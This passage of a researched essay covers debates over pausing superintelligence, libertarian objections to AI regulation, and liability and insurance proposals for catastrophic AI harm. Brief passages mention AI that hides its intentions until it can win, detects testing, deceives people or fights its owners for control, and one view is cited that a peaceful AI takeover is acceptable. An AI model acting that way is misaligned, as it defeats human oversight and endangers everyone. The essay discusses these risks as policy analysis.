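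This break-even figure depends heavily on the assumptions. It halves if AI would prevent only half of all deaths. It also falls as the danger rises, because an early launch saves nobody if the AI kills everyone. With a 20% risk of extinction, a year's delay needs to cut the risk by only 0.6 percentage points, and with a 90% risk, by less than 0.1. If counting people not yet born makes the loss of life from extinction ten times as large, the original figure falls to 0.075 points.

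Dangers other than AI raise the break-even point. Alexander put the chance that AI would destroy the world at about 20%, but thought that without AI there was at least a 50% chance of humanity being dead or in steep decline within a century. That is about 0.7% a year if the risk is constant. If AI would remove this danger, and the decline were as bad as death, the break-even point would roughly double to 1.4 percentage points. But Alexander expected these problems to take a few generations to become critical, so they are a much stronger argument against a permanent ban than against a short pause.

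In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) had already weighed the one-off risk of launching AI against the other dangers it might remove. He was surprised how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He added that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more risk.

Nobody has measured whether safety research reduces the risk of extinction, or how quickly. Someone who expects a year of research to cut the risk from 20% to 18% should want to delay superintelligence for that year, but someone who expects almost no benefit should not, unless they hope it is never built.

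### Bostrom on surgery and timing

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) works through the same trade-off in more detail. He compares the choice to that of a patient with severe heart disease deciding whether to have a dangerous operation, and rejects the common comparison with Russian roulette. Yudkowsky and Soares say that everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence, and Bostrom replies that one could equally say everyone dies if nobody builds it.

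He considers only the interests of people now alive. In his simplest model they have an average of 40 years left, and superintelligence would either kill them at once or give them 1,400 more, which is how long people would live on average if they always had the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. Launching immediately gives them more expected years if (1 − p) × 1,400 is greater than 40, where p is the chance of extinction. This is true for any p below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

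The 97% figure depends heavily on valuing a year of life in the distant future as much as next year. With a 3% discount rate, which makes each year count 3% less than the one before, Bostrom's formulas give a limit of about 44%.

Those limits apply to a choice between launching now and never launching. If waiting makes AI safer, it can be worthwhile even when the risk is well below those limits. In the basic version of this model, people should wait as long as p × (m₀ + r) is greater than m₀ − m₁. Here p is the remaining risk, m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and r is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. The table shows the best delay if safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year.

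| Assumptions | 5% starting risk | 20% | 50% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All future years count equally | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 3% discount rate | None | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 17.4 years |
| 3% discount rate, and life twice as good after launch | None | None | 6.7 years | 12.8 years |
| The same, with some aversion to risk | None | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 14.1 years |

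Bostrom concludes that the best delay is usually modest, and that long delays make sense only if the risk starts very high and safety improves at an intermediate rate. If safety improves quickly, people don't need to wait long, and if it hardly improves, waiting achieves little.

One of his simplifications considerably overstates the harm of delay. To get an average of 40 remaining years, he assumes that 2.5% of people die every year, which would be 200 million deaths in a population of 8 billion. The real number is less than a third of that, because most people now alive are young and will die much later. With no discounting, his formula implies that people should launch once the risk has fallen to about 19% at his death rate, or about 6% at the actual rate of 0.75%. If the risk starts at 20%, using the actual rate lengthens the best delay from eight months to about eleven years, or somewhat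 less because the death rate of people now alive will rise as they age.

In a more elaborate version, Bostrom assumes that safety research will speed up once developers have a system with artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with the full range of human abilities, because they can study the system and use it to help with the research. Safety work reduces the risk at a rate of 70% a year during one phase of about four months, then at 25% a year for the following year. In eight scenarios with a 20% starting risk, the best pause once developers have AGI ranges from zero to 1.3 years. Bostrom summarises the advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means hurrying to build AGI and perhaps pausing before putting it into wide use.

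Yudkowsky would disagree most with this point. He thinks a dangerous system may hide its intentions until it can win, and he notes that current models can often detect when they are being tested. If he is right, the period just after AGI arrives is the worst time to learn how to control it. Bostrom's rates of progress are illustrative, so they can't settle the disagreement.

In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström read the paper as an argument for accelerating AI and called that position abhorrent. But Bostrom is more guarded. He writes that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, and he apparently replied in the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence* that he would not endorse its focus on existing people "all-things-considered". In 2003 he argued that very long delays could be worthwhile if future generations count and the delays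 reduce existential risk.

The 2026 paper also raises a problem for the premise about consent. The old, the sick and the poor have less to lose from an early launch, and many of them have less time to wait. A dying patient who hopes that superintelligence will find a cure never agreed to a halt, just as patients never agreed to the FDA's delays. A libertarian can answer that the patient may risk her own life on an untested drug but may not risk her neighbours' lives. This answer works only for someone who thinks the neighbours are in serious danger.

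### Objections to the exception

Almost every regulator thinks their own field is special. Mowshowitz makes fun of people who say they hate regulation except in one case, such as a technologist who is usually wary of safety rules but wanted a law requiring the AI that controls a moving robot to run on the robot itself, in case a lost connection led it to crush a toddler. Mowshowitz makes his own exception for AI. The best defence is that the premises justify an exception only when a failure could leave too few people alive to sue the maker and change the rules. Most fields fail this test, including housing and drugs, and so does the robot. This does not show that AI passes, but it does mean that an exception for AI would not justify all the others.

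The exception might still spread in practice, as Caplan warned that narrow agencies do. An AI agency could soon regulate chatbots' opinions or protect jobs, and voters may not distinguish a campaign against superintelligence from one against technology. Mowshowitz thought the pause letter encouraged this by grouping propaganda and job losses with human extinction. He points out that the worried camp generally asks for rules aimed at the largest developers and warns against regulating particular uses of AI.

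Emergency powers can also outlast the emergency. Alexander reports that Matthew Barnett, a participant in a 2023 debate on pausing AI, cited temporary moratoria on genetic engineering that became permanent. Bostrom worries that an AI pause could become permanent too, and that enforcing it could make the world more totalitarian. He compares a society that keeps postponing superintelligence to a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. Each time the pause was due to end, the people in charge might be healthy enough to prefer waiting a little longer. He is less worried about a leading company pausing to use its head start for safety work, because that pause would end when a competitor caught up.

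Alexander thinks it is "silly to worry about world dictatorships" here, because treaties usually fail by being too weak. He expects public support for a ban to collapse once it threatens people's laptops and gaming computers. He also doubts that a ban could last without a police state once home computers can train a dangerous AI. When he entered drastic restrictions on computing power into a forecasting tool, they delayed the predicted arrival of superintelligence from 2040 to 2070 at the latest.

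That is some reassurance about tyranny but weakens the case for the ban. If a halt ended because enforcement had become impossible, superintelligence would arrive when governments had the least control over it. Alexander himself is not entirely reassured, because people a century ago would not have believed that California could effectively ban housebuilding without a police state.

Dean Ball, a policy writer and self-described classical liberal, opposes "literally almost all AI regulation" in Hyperdimensional's *Before Leviathan Wakes*. He raises the old problem of knowledge. According to the interviewer Robert Wiblin, Ball thinks nobody yet knows enough about the technology or its economics to govern it. Early rules might target rogue AI when the real danger was concentrated power, or regulate models by their computing power when regulating companies would be better. They might also entrench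 institutions that the AI industry had captured.

As with More's case against planners, a ban needs less knowledge than detailed management would. Alexander's point about the direction of regulatory failure also helps supporters of a halt, since an ignorant official who rejects everything will at least prevent the dangerous projects. But the knowledge problem returns when someone has to decide whether to lift the halt. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, calls halting development "red-lighting" and approving further progress "green-lighting". Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes here for himself, thinks a wiser civilisation would restrain AI a good deal, despite what people alive today would lose. He expects an international body to find green-lighting harder than red-lighting, partly because member countries might have to share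 their algorithms. A regulator that could only say no would block the benefits that Mowshowitz, Alexander and Yudkowsky all hope for eventually.

Failed predictions of disaster also count against treating AI as an exception. Many people have confidently announced the end of the world, and OpenAI's fears about GPT-2 in 2019 looked exaggerated within months. But nobody can look back on their own extinction, so humanity's survival so far is weak evidence about a new danger. False alarms about smaller harms are better evidence, since people would have noticed if those harms had happened, and such false alarms are a fair reason to trust the same forecasters less. Bostrom adds that if advocates demand a pause too early and no catastrophe follows, people may ignore them when a pause would be useful.

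The harm done by a false alarm depends on why it is false. If AI would have been powerful and safe, a halt could mean up to 60 million deaths a year that AI would have prevented. If AI was never going to be powerful enough to kill everyone, it probably wasn't going to end death either, and the halt would do far less harm.

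## Libertarian charges of statism and betrayal, 2023–2026

Many libertarians did not accept that AI was an exception. Some had known Yudkowsky on the Extropian list, while others came from venture capital, politics or journalism and had never belonged to a movement with him. Only those who knew him from the list could fairly have accused him of betrayal, but most of them just argued that he was wrong.

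### Yudkowsky's old companions

Max More attacked the pause letter in April 2023. *AI Apocalypse* (Cannon, 2023) quotes him calling the six-month moratorium "a terrible idea" and saying that bombing data centres and jailing researchers would be even worse. More expected China and Russia to ignore a pause, and he feared a "hardware overhang", in which chips would keep improving while training stopped, so that AI would jump ahead when the pause ended. But he supported some caution, such as not connecting powerful AI to dangerous systems.

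In a second essay, More discussed a list of eight conditions that would all have to hold before AI could destroy humanity, including that it be deceptive, uncontrollable and able to improve itself. Multiplying their probabilities gives a very small number, about 0.4% if each condition has a 50% chance. Wood (2023), in *The rise of AI*, objected that AI could cause a catastrophe in several ways, whose chances add up. More replied that the multiplication had made him uneasy too, though he thought it mostly suited the particular scenario of AI doom.

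Even for that scenario, the result depends on how the conditions are related. An AI that can improve itself is probably also harder to control. If the first condition has a 50% chance, and each of the others has a 90% chance once the earlier ones hold, the product is about 24%.

Robin Hanson's disagreement predated the calls for a pause. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, recorded in 2019, he said it was too early to put much effort into AI risk because people would understand the problem better later. In Quillette's *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), he predicted that many organisations would offer competing AIs, and that customers and the law would push them to make those AIs behave. He argued that an organisation would usually suffer most of the damage if its AI misbehaved, so it would have good reason to test for faults.

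Hanson thought fear of AI was really fear of change. In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, published on Overcoming Bias, he argued that our descendants will have values we dislike whether or not they are machines, and that voters who saw this clearly might stop one technology after another "until progress grinds to a halt". A reader replied that he and his friends welcomed new technology in general and feared only superhuman AI. That description fits Yudkowsky. But Hanson also seems less troubled than most people by the prospect of AIs running civilisation, so long as they take over by fair and peaceful means.

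Perry Metzger, who had helped run the Extropian list, argued persistently with Yudkowsky on Twitter and complained about the influence of billionaire effective altruists. He also took the dispute into politics. Alliance for the Future, a Washington nonprofit formed to oppose "the escalating panic around AI", lists him as chairman on its *About Us* page.

Mark Miller, a computer scientist long associated with the Foresight Institute, shares more of Yudkowsky's premises. In their discussion *Eliezer Yudkowsky vs Mark Miller*, both treat superintelligence as dangerous, but Miller wants to spread power among many parties and preserve human institutions as AI develops. The surviving Extropian list is divided too. One poster in the 2024 thread *Elizier-like AI hysteria* [sic] supported balanced regulation and hoped the United States would set an example.

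None of these arguments amounts to a charge of betrayal. *The Sysop and the Cassandra* comes closest to a personal criticism. Its author, a blogger who remembers Yudkowsky's talk of around 2001, thinks Yudkowsky went from wanting one machine to control everything to believing that any machine will kill everyone, and that both positions are absolutist. He considers Yudkowsky consistently wrong rather than disloyal, and credits him with making people take the danger seriously.

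In the wider dispute, it was a safety supporter who used the word "traitor". Barnett reports in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform* that a prominent effective altruist publicly called him a "sellout and traitor" because he had co-founded an AI company.

### Opponents from venture capital and politics

Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, made the charge of statism most plainly. His *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* of October 2023 lists statism and central planning among the enemies of progress, and describes "existential risk" as a slogan of a long campaign against technology. It also cites Hayek's argument against central planners, which was the basis of More's case in 1991. But Andreessen had not belonged to the Extropian circle, so he was not accusing former allies of betrayal.

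In October 2025 David Sacks, an investor who became President Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to win regulations that would favour it. *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* reports his accusation alongside questions from OpenAI's Jason Kwon about the motives of nonprofits that had criticised OpenAI. Safety advocates called this intimidation.

Metzger's nonprofit brought old and new opponents together. Its first executive director was Brian Chau, a former machine learning engineer who writes a newsletter on AI. Its board includes Guillaume Verdon, a founder of effective accelerationism, a movement that wants technology to advance as fast as possible. Verdon is a newcomer, but the name of his company, Extropic, sounds like "Extropian."

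*The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* (Landau-Taylor, 2025), an essay for Palladium magazine, reports that the libertarian investor Peter Thiel donated to Yudkowsky's institute, met a founder of DeepMind at one of its events, and became that company's first investor. But in private lectures in autumn 2025, The Washington Post reported, Thiel described a modern Antichrist as a Luddite who wants to stop all science, and gave Yudkowsky as an example. Thiel had been a donor rather than a companion on the list. His charge that Yudkowsky had become an enemy of science was harsher than anything More or Hanson wrote.

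### The January 2026 debate

On January 9, 2026, More, Sandberg, Yudkowsky and the transhumanist designer Natasha Vita-More, another veteran of the list, met online for an unmoderated discussion. The announcement, *AI and Human Change*, called them "Four longtime friends with different views". But the host, the Human+ AI Project, criticizes Yudkowsky on its website, arguing that his metaphors leave out the feedback and oversight that real systems have and present a possibility as a certainty.

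More argued that we are all dying of ageing and that AI might save us, so excessive caution could also be fatal. Stellar Moments' *Four Thinkers, One Question* (2026), an unsigned summary of the video, reports him saying that only a global authoritarian regime could prevent people from building AI. He also asked why AIs with different training and under different pressures would all turn against humans. Yudkowsky answered that an AI with a thousand goals, none of them friendly to you, is no safer than an AI with one.

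Vita-More asked what he would do about people who broke an agreement. Yudkowsky imagined that the United States and China had banned AI and that North Korea had defected. The two powers would bomb its data centres with conventional weapons, because they feared AI more than a nuclear attack. North Korea, unlike the countries in the usual precedents, has nuclear weapons. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026), written by a self-described hardline supporter of AI, reports that Yudkowsky would count the bombing as a success if humanity survived, even if it started a conventional war.

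Sandberg took a position between the two men. As in 2001, he preferred countermeasures to central control. He favoured several layers of imperfect safeguards, though he conceded they would eventually fail. He pointed out that antivirus companies and friendly hackers can contain computer viruses without central control, whereas nuclear weapons require it. He suggested AI lies somewhere between. He thought treaties were more effective than people assume, but that AI would be harder to monitor as it came to need less computing power.

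The four agreed more about enhancing humans. Sandberg has long supported uploading human brains into computers, and Yudkowsky had some hope for it too. He imagined a hundred "extremely paranoid" uploaded people who would modify one member of the group, check the result, and slowly work up to solving alignment. He trusted this more than building an AI from scratch because many humans start out friendly, and an observer could tell whether the change had made them smarter.

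Yudkowsky told the others that they had "factual predictive differences here, not value differences". He was mostly right about the people in the discussion, who all wanted humanity to survive and grow more intelligent. But two people who agreed on every prediction could still disagree about how much freedom to give up for a given reduction in risk. Some opponents of regulation even say that extinction would be better than permanent totalitarian rule.

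### Tyranny and monopoly

Ben Landau-Taylor takes the charge of tyranny further than More did. He argues that as dangerous systems take less computing power to build, the limit on how much people may keep at home will have to fall, and officials will push for more surveillance and eventually seize computers that were once legal. Yudkowsky wants the halt to last until enhanced humans can solve alignment. Landau-Taylor allows 25 years to develop the enhancement, which he considers wildly optimistic, and another 25 for the enhanced children to grow up. He thinks a century or several centuries is more likely.

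Uploading adults would avoid the second 25 years, but nobody knows when that will be possible either. Landau-Taylor does concede that if all of Yudkowsky's premises were true and the halt could be enforced, the plan would at least help with the problem, unlike any other political proposal he knows of.

MIRI answers that the alternatives to a halt also threaten freedom. Its *Summary* (2026) compares a halt with a national project in which the United States uses AI to seek a decisive advantage over the rest of the world. MIRI expects an "off switch" built through international cooperation to lower the risk of war and help prevent lasting authoritarian rule. This is a good reply to someone who assumes that freedom is safe without a treaty, but it does less to answer Landau-Taylor, who worries about the later decades of a halt. MIRI's treaty drafters had conceded that better methods could eventually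 make home computers dangerous.

The charge that regulation entrenches large companies has a separate history. In a 2023 essay for his firm, a16z, Andreessen borrowed the economists' story of Baptists and bootleggers. Baptists supported Prohibition because they sincerely thought drink was harmful, while bootleggers supported it because they could sell illegal drink. He argued that sincere believers in AI risk provide cover for companies that want the government to protect them from competitors, "even when the Baptists are right". His example was the banking reform after the 2008 crisis, which left the biggest banks bigger. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because several of those banks grew by buying failing rivals during the crisis, before the reform passed.

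More had a similar worry about a central Department of AI. In his reply to Wood, he recommended the work of Gordon Tullock, an economist who studied how people use government to gain advantages over others, and cited the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission as an agency that does harm. Wood had argued that regulators could allow small errors and be strict only about those that might ruin everyone. More answered that this was easy to say but that agencies have their own incentives.

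Matthew Petti, writing in Reason in September 2026, warned that safety rules would leave AI in the hands of an "unaccountable monopoly". He thought the public would lose its understanding of the technology and the tools to defend itself. His example was the more hopeful ending of *AI 2027*, an earlier AI Futures Project scenario, in which the US president takes control of the AI companies and a benevolent AI ends up running a world government. But a scenario is not necessarily a recommendation, and the plan the same group proposed in 2026 would require companies to publish their research so that others could keep up.

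These objections have more force against licences than against a halt. A company that already has lawyers and safety staff can comply with a licensing scheme more easily than a new competitor can, and might quietly welcome it. It would gain much less from a treaty that stopped it from training new models. But a campaign for a halt might produce only a licensing scheme. *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk*, a collection of short stories about rules that backfire, describes this sort of outcome. Economists can study whether particular rules favour large companies, but Sacks's accusation against Anthropic was about its motives. Proving it would take evidence of what the company's leaders intended, since a sincere company might support the same law.

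### Deaths from delay

Andreessen's manifesto contains the harshest version of the claim that slowing AI causes deaths. He wrote that a death that AI could have prevented, had people been allowed to build it, "is a form of murder". This position is unusual for a libertarian. Most libertarians distinguish sharply between killing someone and failing to save them, so they could not call a company murderous for choosing to develop AI slowly. They could more easily blame a government that forbids a rescue, as More blamed the Food and Drug Administration in 1991.

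Yudkowsky used to make this point himself. In an earlier essay he wrote of "the many silent deaths of regulation" and thought they outweighed the few visible deaths from not regulating. He has not had to abandon that view to support a pause on AI, because he thinks superintelligence would also kill the patients whom a delay would harm.

On his blog, dw2, David Wood discusses the common estimate that ageing kills about 100,000 people a day, or roughly 36 million a year. He argues that researchers could use existing AI and biotechnology to treat ageing without building superintelligence, so people don't have to choose between accepting those deaths and joining a reckless race. If this worked, it would weaken the charge considerably, but nobody knows whether those tools are good enough. People who disagree about how much harm delay would do are therefore making different predictions about medicine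 as well as AI. They also have to decide how much weight to give future generations, which no discovery about AI or medicine can settle.

### Apocalyptic belief

The accusation that AI safety is a religion appears in many versions. Andreessen traced the fear of AI to the Greek myth of Prometheus, and More pointed out that people have predicted global disasters for centuries and enjoy imagining the end of the world. Petti saw "an almost religious belief" in superintelligence among both the people who build AI and those who want to stop it.

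Petti took his list of their beliefs from the philosopher Émile Torres, who criticises both camps and uses the acronym TESCREAL. Petti explains that its second E stands for effective altruism. The first stands for Extropianism, so a libertarian magazine was criticising the safety movement with a term that also covers a movement founded to promote free markets. Many of the safety movement's transhumanist critics share the hopes that Torres objects to. The Mindplex writer, for example, thinks the future belongs to AIs and wants people to regard them as their "mind children".

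Landau-Taylor's comparison is more careful. He observes that the apostles said nobody could know when Christ would return, while many of their followers expected it in their own lifetimes, and that communists and environmentalists followed a similar pattern. He thinks Yudkowsky is also less committed to early dates than many of his followers. But Landau-Taylor acknowledges that we can't judge from such patterns whether a prediction is true. They are a reason to check the forecasters' evidence, and in January 2025 he thought there was no good evidence that superintelligence was near. AI has advanced so much since then that this part of his essay is now much less convincing.

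The religious charge is also hard to reconcile with the charge of regulatory capture, because someone who sincerely believes the world is ending is not pretending to believe it for profit. Andreessen avoided this contradiction by attributing the two motives to different people, but many later critics did not. He also wrote that identifying people's motives was not enough and that one had to consider their arguments.

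### Warnings that helped start AI companies

Landau-Taylor's best-supported charge is that the people who feared AI helped create the companies building it. Besides Thiel, he names Jaan Tallinn, a major donor to the rationalists, as an important early investor in DeepMind. OpenAI's founders drew on Yudkowsky's arguments about the power of AI, and Musk and Sutskever attended a Future of Life Institute conference months before they co-founded OpenAI. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of effective altruism, directed $30 million to OpenAI. From 2015 to 2022, leading effective altruists encouraged AI companies to recruit at their conferences.

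*Book Review*, which is far more sympathetic to Yudkowsky, agrees that the warnings were "intoxicating" and mentions Greg Brockman, another of OpenAI's founders. Landau-Taylor says the result was foreseeable. In 2013 he asked two leading rationalists, one of them the head of MIRI, whether raising awareness might speed up AI. Both thought it plausible, he recalls, but neither gave him any reason to think the benefits would outweigh that risk.

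In the LessWrong discussion of *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, one commenter objected to treating "doomers" as a single movement. The objection is reasonable, since people who funded a laboratory in 2015 may have had little to do with people who marched against one in 2024. But it does not defend Yudkowsky's own institute, whose events and arguments appear repeatedly in this history. It is much harder to judge the effect of the warnings, because other people might have founded similar companies a few years later.

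The charge is about facts, and if true, it is a reason to doubt the movement's political judgement but not a reason to think AI is safe. Landau-Taylor concludes from it that if activists persuade Washington that AI is supremely powerful, the government will build it for the military instead of stopping it. His objection is not especially libertarian, and he would rather repair government, universities and companies so that they can cope with whatever arrives.

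### The backlash of September 2026

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and posted a warning about AI on Twitter that drew 173 million views. Weeks of news coverage and a wave of attacks on safety advocates followed. The Daily Wire's *Only a Few People Win From AI Hysteria*, for instance, presented his warning as a pitch for government regulation at home and abroad.

In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, an analysis for the newsletter Model Republic, Tyler Johnston (2026) used keyword searches and AI tools to collect more than 10,000 tweets and identify dozens of accounts promoting them. He sorted the tweets into nine lines of attack. Some called effective altruism a "doomer cult" or linked AI safety to the "woke left", and others criticised METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. All nine had circulated before, but each became much more common after Coxon resigned.

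Johnston concluded that much of the material came from an overlapping group of accounts linked to the AI industry, its political organisations and the White House. He named Andreessen Horowitz, the industry-affiliated group Leading the Future, and Metzger's Alliance for the Future. But he acknowledged that safety groups are also well funded and deserve scepticism. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) had reported in April that wealthy donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade persuading elite institutions to take the danger seriously. Johnston also found prolific critics with no known industry ties, including the technology commentator Brian Roemmele, and a few on the left who thought the fear was industry hype.

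The analysis is good evidence that people with a financial interest were spreading these attacks, but weaker evidence that they coordinated. A resignation seen by so many people would have produced a burst of criticism anyway. Johnston selected accounts because they were promoting the attacks, so his figures can't show what share of all criticism came from the industry. He also has a side in the dispute, as the founder of the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies.

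At least one of the nine lines of attack, the claim that existing liability law can substitute for regulation, did not concern motives or reputations. More and Hanson had both defended versions of that claim in 2023, two years before Leading the Future began.

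## Liability, insurance and private regulators, 2019–2026

More and Hanson wanted courts rather than regulators to deal with harm from AI. Ordinary liability law gives a company a reason to be careful if it expects to pay for accidents, but a company whose AI kills a million people can't pay for the harm, and if the AI kills everyone, nobody is left to sue. Since 2019 several economists and lawyers have tried to fix this weakness, or to find private overseers for AI companies, while giving officials as little power as possible to decide in advance how anyone may build AI.

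### Hanson's formula

American law usually makes people pay for an accident only if they were careless. It applies strict liability to unusual and dangerous activities, such as blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger, so people must pay however careful they were. Hanson's *Foom Liability*, published on Overcoming Bias, proposed strict liability for AI that improves itself explosively, which enthusiasts call "foom". He thought so many things had to go wrong together for such an AI to kill everyone that near misses, such as an AI trying and failing to hide its plans, should be much more common. If owners had to pay heavily for near misses, they would work to prevent them, which would also make the worst case less likely.

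Hanson's formula for the damages is D = (M + H) × F^N. H is the harm to the victims, M is a fixed sum, and F is a multiplier greater than one. N is how many of eight conditions contributed to the harm. Seven concern the AI: it was improving itself, acting as an agent, working on a wide range of tasks, deceiving people on purpose, changing its values greatly, fighting its owners for control, or stealing from others. The eighth is that its owners monitored it negligently.

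With M set at $10 million and F at 2, the owner of an AI that did $10 million of damage would owe $80 million if two of the conditions applied and $5.1 billion if all eight did. Hanson would also require developers to carry insurance as proof that they could pay.

Hanson was less worried about AI than Yudkowsky and offered the formula as a compromise. He wanted a "robust" policy, one that would do a lot of good if the danger was real and little harm if it was not, so that people who disagreed about the danger could argue about M and F instead. Yudkowsky replied that he could see the scheme "actually helping" if it were enforced worldwide, which would itself require an international agreement.

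### Pricing a disaster that has not happened

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, has worked out the near-miss idea in more detail. In a 2024 podcast interview, AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, he said that when an AI accident could easily have been far worse, courts should add punitive damages to the victims' compensation. The developer would then pay for having risked harm too large for it ever to compensate.

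Weil gives the example of a system with a one in 10,000 chance of killing a million people. Suppose each life is worth $10 million, roughly the figure US agencies use, and the developer has $20 billion in assets and insurance. Suppose the same flaw also has a 10% chance of causing a small accident that does $100 million in damage.

| | Small accident | Vast accident |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 10% | 1 in 10,000 |
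| Harm | $100 million | $10 trillion |
| Average harm (chance × harm) | $10 million | $1 billion |
| Developer's average bill, compensation only | $10 million | $2 million |
| Developer's average bill with punitive damages | $1.008 billion | $2 million |

If the developer owes only compensation, it can ignore $998 million of the average harm, because it would go bankrupt long before paying for the vast accident. To charge for that harm, a court must collect the money when the small accident happens. It divides $998 million by the 10% chance of the small accident and adds the result, $9.98 billion, to the $100 million in compensation. The developer can just about afford the total.

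Suppose a safety measure would halve both risks and cost $300 million. If the developer were liable only for compensation, the measure would save it an average of $6 million, so a developer that cared only about money would not adopt it. Adding punitive damages would raise the average saving to $505 million, and the same developer would then pay for the measure.

Weil's example also includes a one in a million chance of human extinction. At the same price per life, that chance of 8 billion deaths would add $80 billion to the average harm, and punitive damages would have to rise to about $810 billion. The developer could pay only $20 billion, so its average bill could not go much above $2 billion. The scheme can therefore charge much more fully for a risk of mass death than for a risk of extinction, unless small accidents are common enough to spread the cost.

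### Objections to the near-miss scheme

American courts could not make this award today. They generally require malice or recklessness for punitive damages, and the Supreme Court has said that the Constitution rarely allows them to reach ten times the compensation. In the example they are about a hundred times. A commentary for the Institute for Law & AI argues in response that punitive damages exist to add deterrence when compensation alone deters too little, and that the malice requirement serves this purpose badly. A legislature could drop that requirement but could not override a constitutional limit.

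Weil would leave the estimate of one in 10,000 to juries, who would hear experts for each side and decide what risk the developer should have recognised when it released the system. He thinks jurors' errors will do little harm as long as they aren't biased in one direction, because developers respond to what they expect to pay on average. But jurors could easily share a bias. If they all put the risk at one in a million, the punitive damages would fall from $9.98 billion to about $100 million. Hanson's formula avoids this problem because it doesn't require an estimate of the chance of extinction, though a jury would still have to decide whether an AI's values had "changed greatly".

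A more serious objection is that developers might prevent the small accidents that serve as warnings without reducing the larger danger. Suppose a cheap patch cuts the chance of the small accident from 10% to 1% but does nothing about the vast one. If the court's award stayed the same, the developer's average bill would fall from about $1 billion to about $100 million, even though the million people would be no safer.

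In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil accepts that this could happen. He proposes making punitive damages large only when the measures that would have prevented the small harm would also have reduced the large one. This removes most of the reward for a superficial patch, but a developer would still pay almost nothing for a danger that no smaller, related harm precedes.

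Weil concedes that liability can deter large incidents only if they are associated with smaller, more likely ones. Yudkowsky fears a large incident without smaller ones, caused by an AI that behaves well until it is strong enough to win. Writing for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil also acknowledges that liability can't deal with races. If one company's progress pushes its rivals to be less careful, no court could reasonably make that company pay for what the rivals do.

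### Compulsory insurance and the nuclear precedent

A large award deters a company only if it has the money to pay. Compulsory insurance is meant to ensure that it does, and the usual precedent is the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Electricity companies had refused to build nuclear plants until insurance limited what an accident could cost them. For a single accident, the act now provides about $500 million from ordinary insurers and about $13 billion from the operators of all US reactors, with government backing. In Europe, the Paris Convention has a similar arrangement. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* lists its layers as at least €700 million from private insurance, €500 million from national insurance and €300 million backed by several states.

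In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), the researcher Cristian Trout adapted this model for AI. Trout proposed that developers of the most advanced models should be strictly liable for events that cause, or easily could have caused, a catastrophe. Only the developer would be liable, so victims would not have to work out which of several companies to sue. Liability would be capped to keep premiums affordable, and Trout doubted that a cap much above $200 billion would make developers any more careful.

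Trout's most interesting argument for compulsory insurance is that the companies moving fastest in the race to build AI are likely to be the ones that most underestimate the danger. The threat of a lawsuit does little to deter people who don't expect an accident, but they would have to pay an insurance premium now, and an insurer less optimistic than they are would set the amount.

Insurers might also improve safety directly. Nuclear insurers send engineers to inspect plants. The utilities' mutual insurer also requires its members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that carries out its own inspections. When one utility ignored the institute's warnings, the institute took them to the utility's board and to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs. The institute is a private body, but part of its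 power came from the threat of government action.

Critics of the comparison object that nuclear technology, unlike AI, has centralised control and clear physical limits. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) replies that this objection concerns nuclear weapons, while the insurance precedent comes from civilian power stations. This answers only part of the objection, because a reactor stays where its operator built it, while the developer of an open-weight model may be unable to control how strangers use it or to buy insurance against that use.

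### What insurers can cover

Trout estimated in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) that commercial insurers can cover at most about $20 billion for one company. Weil's estimate was nearer $10 billion. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft each have net assets of hundreds of billions of dollars, so they could pay $20 billion without insurance. Trout thinks insurance would be useful for such companies mainly because it would correct overconfidence and because an insurer would pay for safety research that no company wants to fund for its rivals' benefit.

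Insurers don't always make their customers safer. Trout cites cases in which they charged too little to win business, or encouraged customers to comply superficially and hide information. The proposed remedy is a single specialised insurer for AI catastrophes, preferably owned jointly by the developers, with a ban on companies insuring themselves through a subsidiary. This insurer would be much like a regulator. It would have no competitors to undercut, and its customers could not leave because the law would require them to have a policy.

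Insurers also lack data, because they normally set prices from past losses and there have been no AI catastrophes. Trout points out that nuclear insurers had the same problem and modelled how accidents could happen instead of counting them. Even past losses from ordinary AI failures soon become a poor guide to future ones. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), Trout, Koyejo and colleagues note that the length of task an AI agent can complete alone is doubling about every four months. They want insurers to base prices partly on tests of each system's performance, as some already test a customer's computer security.

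No insurer could pay out after human extinction, so Trout's *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) proposes that the government charge developers a compulsory fee in advance, in proportion to the risk. The fee, effectively a tax, would fund safety research. The government would estimate the risk by surveying experts, including the developers, with a scoring method designed to reward honest answers. Collecting the fee in advance means that no court has to survive the disaster to award damages, but the fee's accuracy would depend on the survey, and experts' estimates of extinction risk differ widely.

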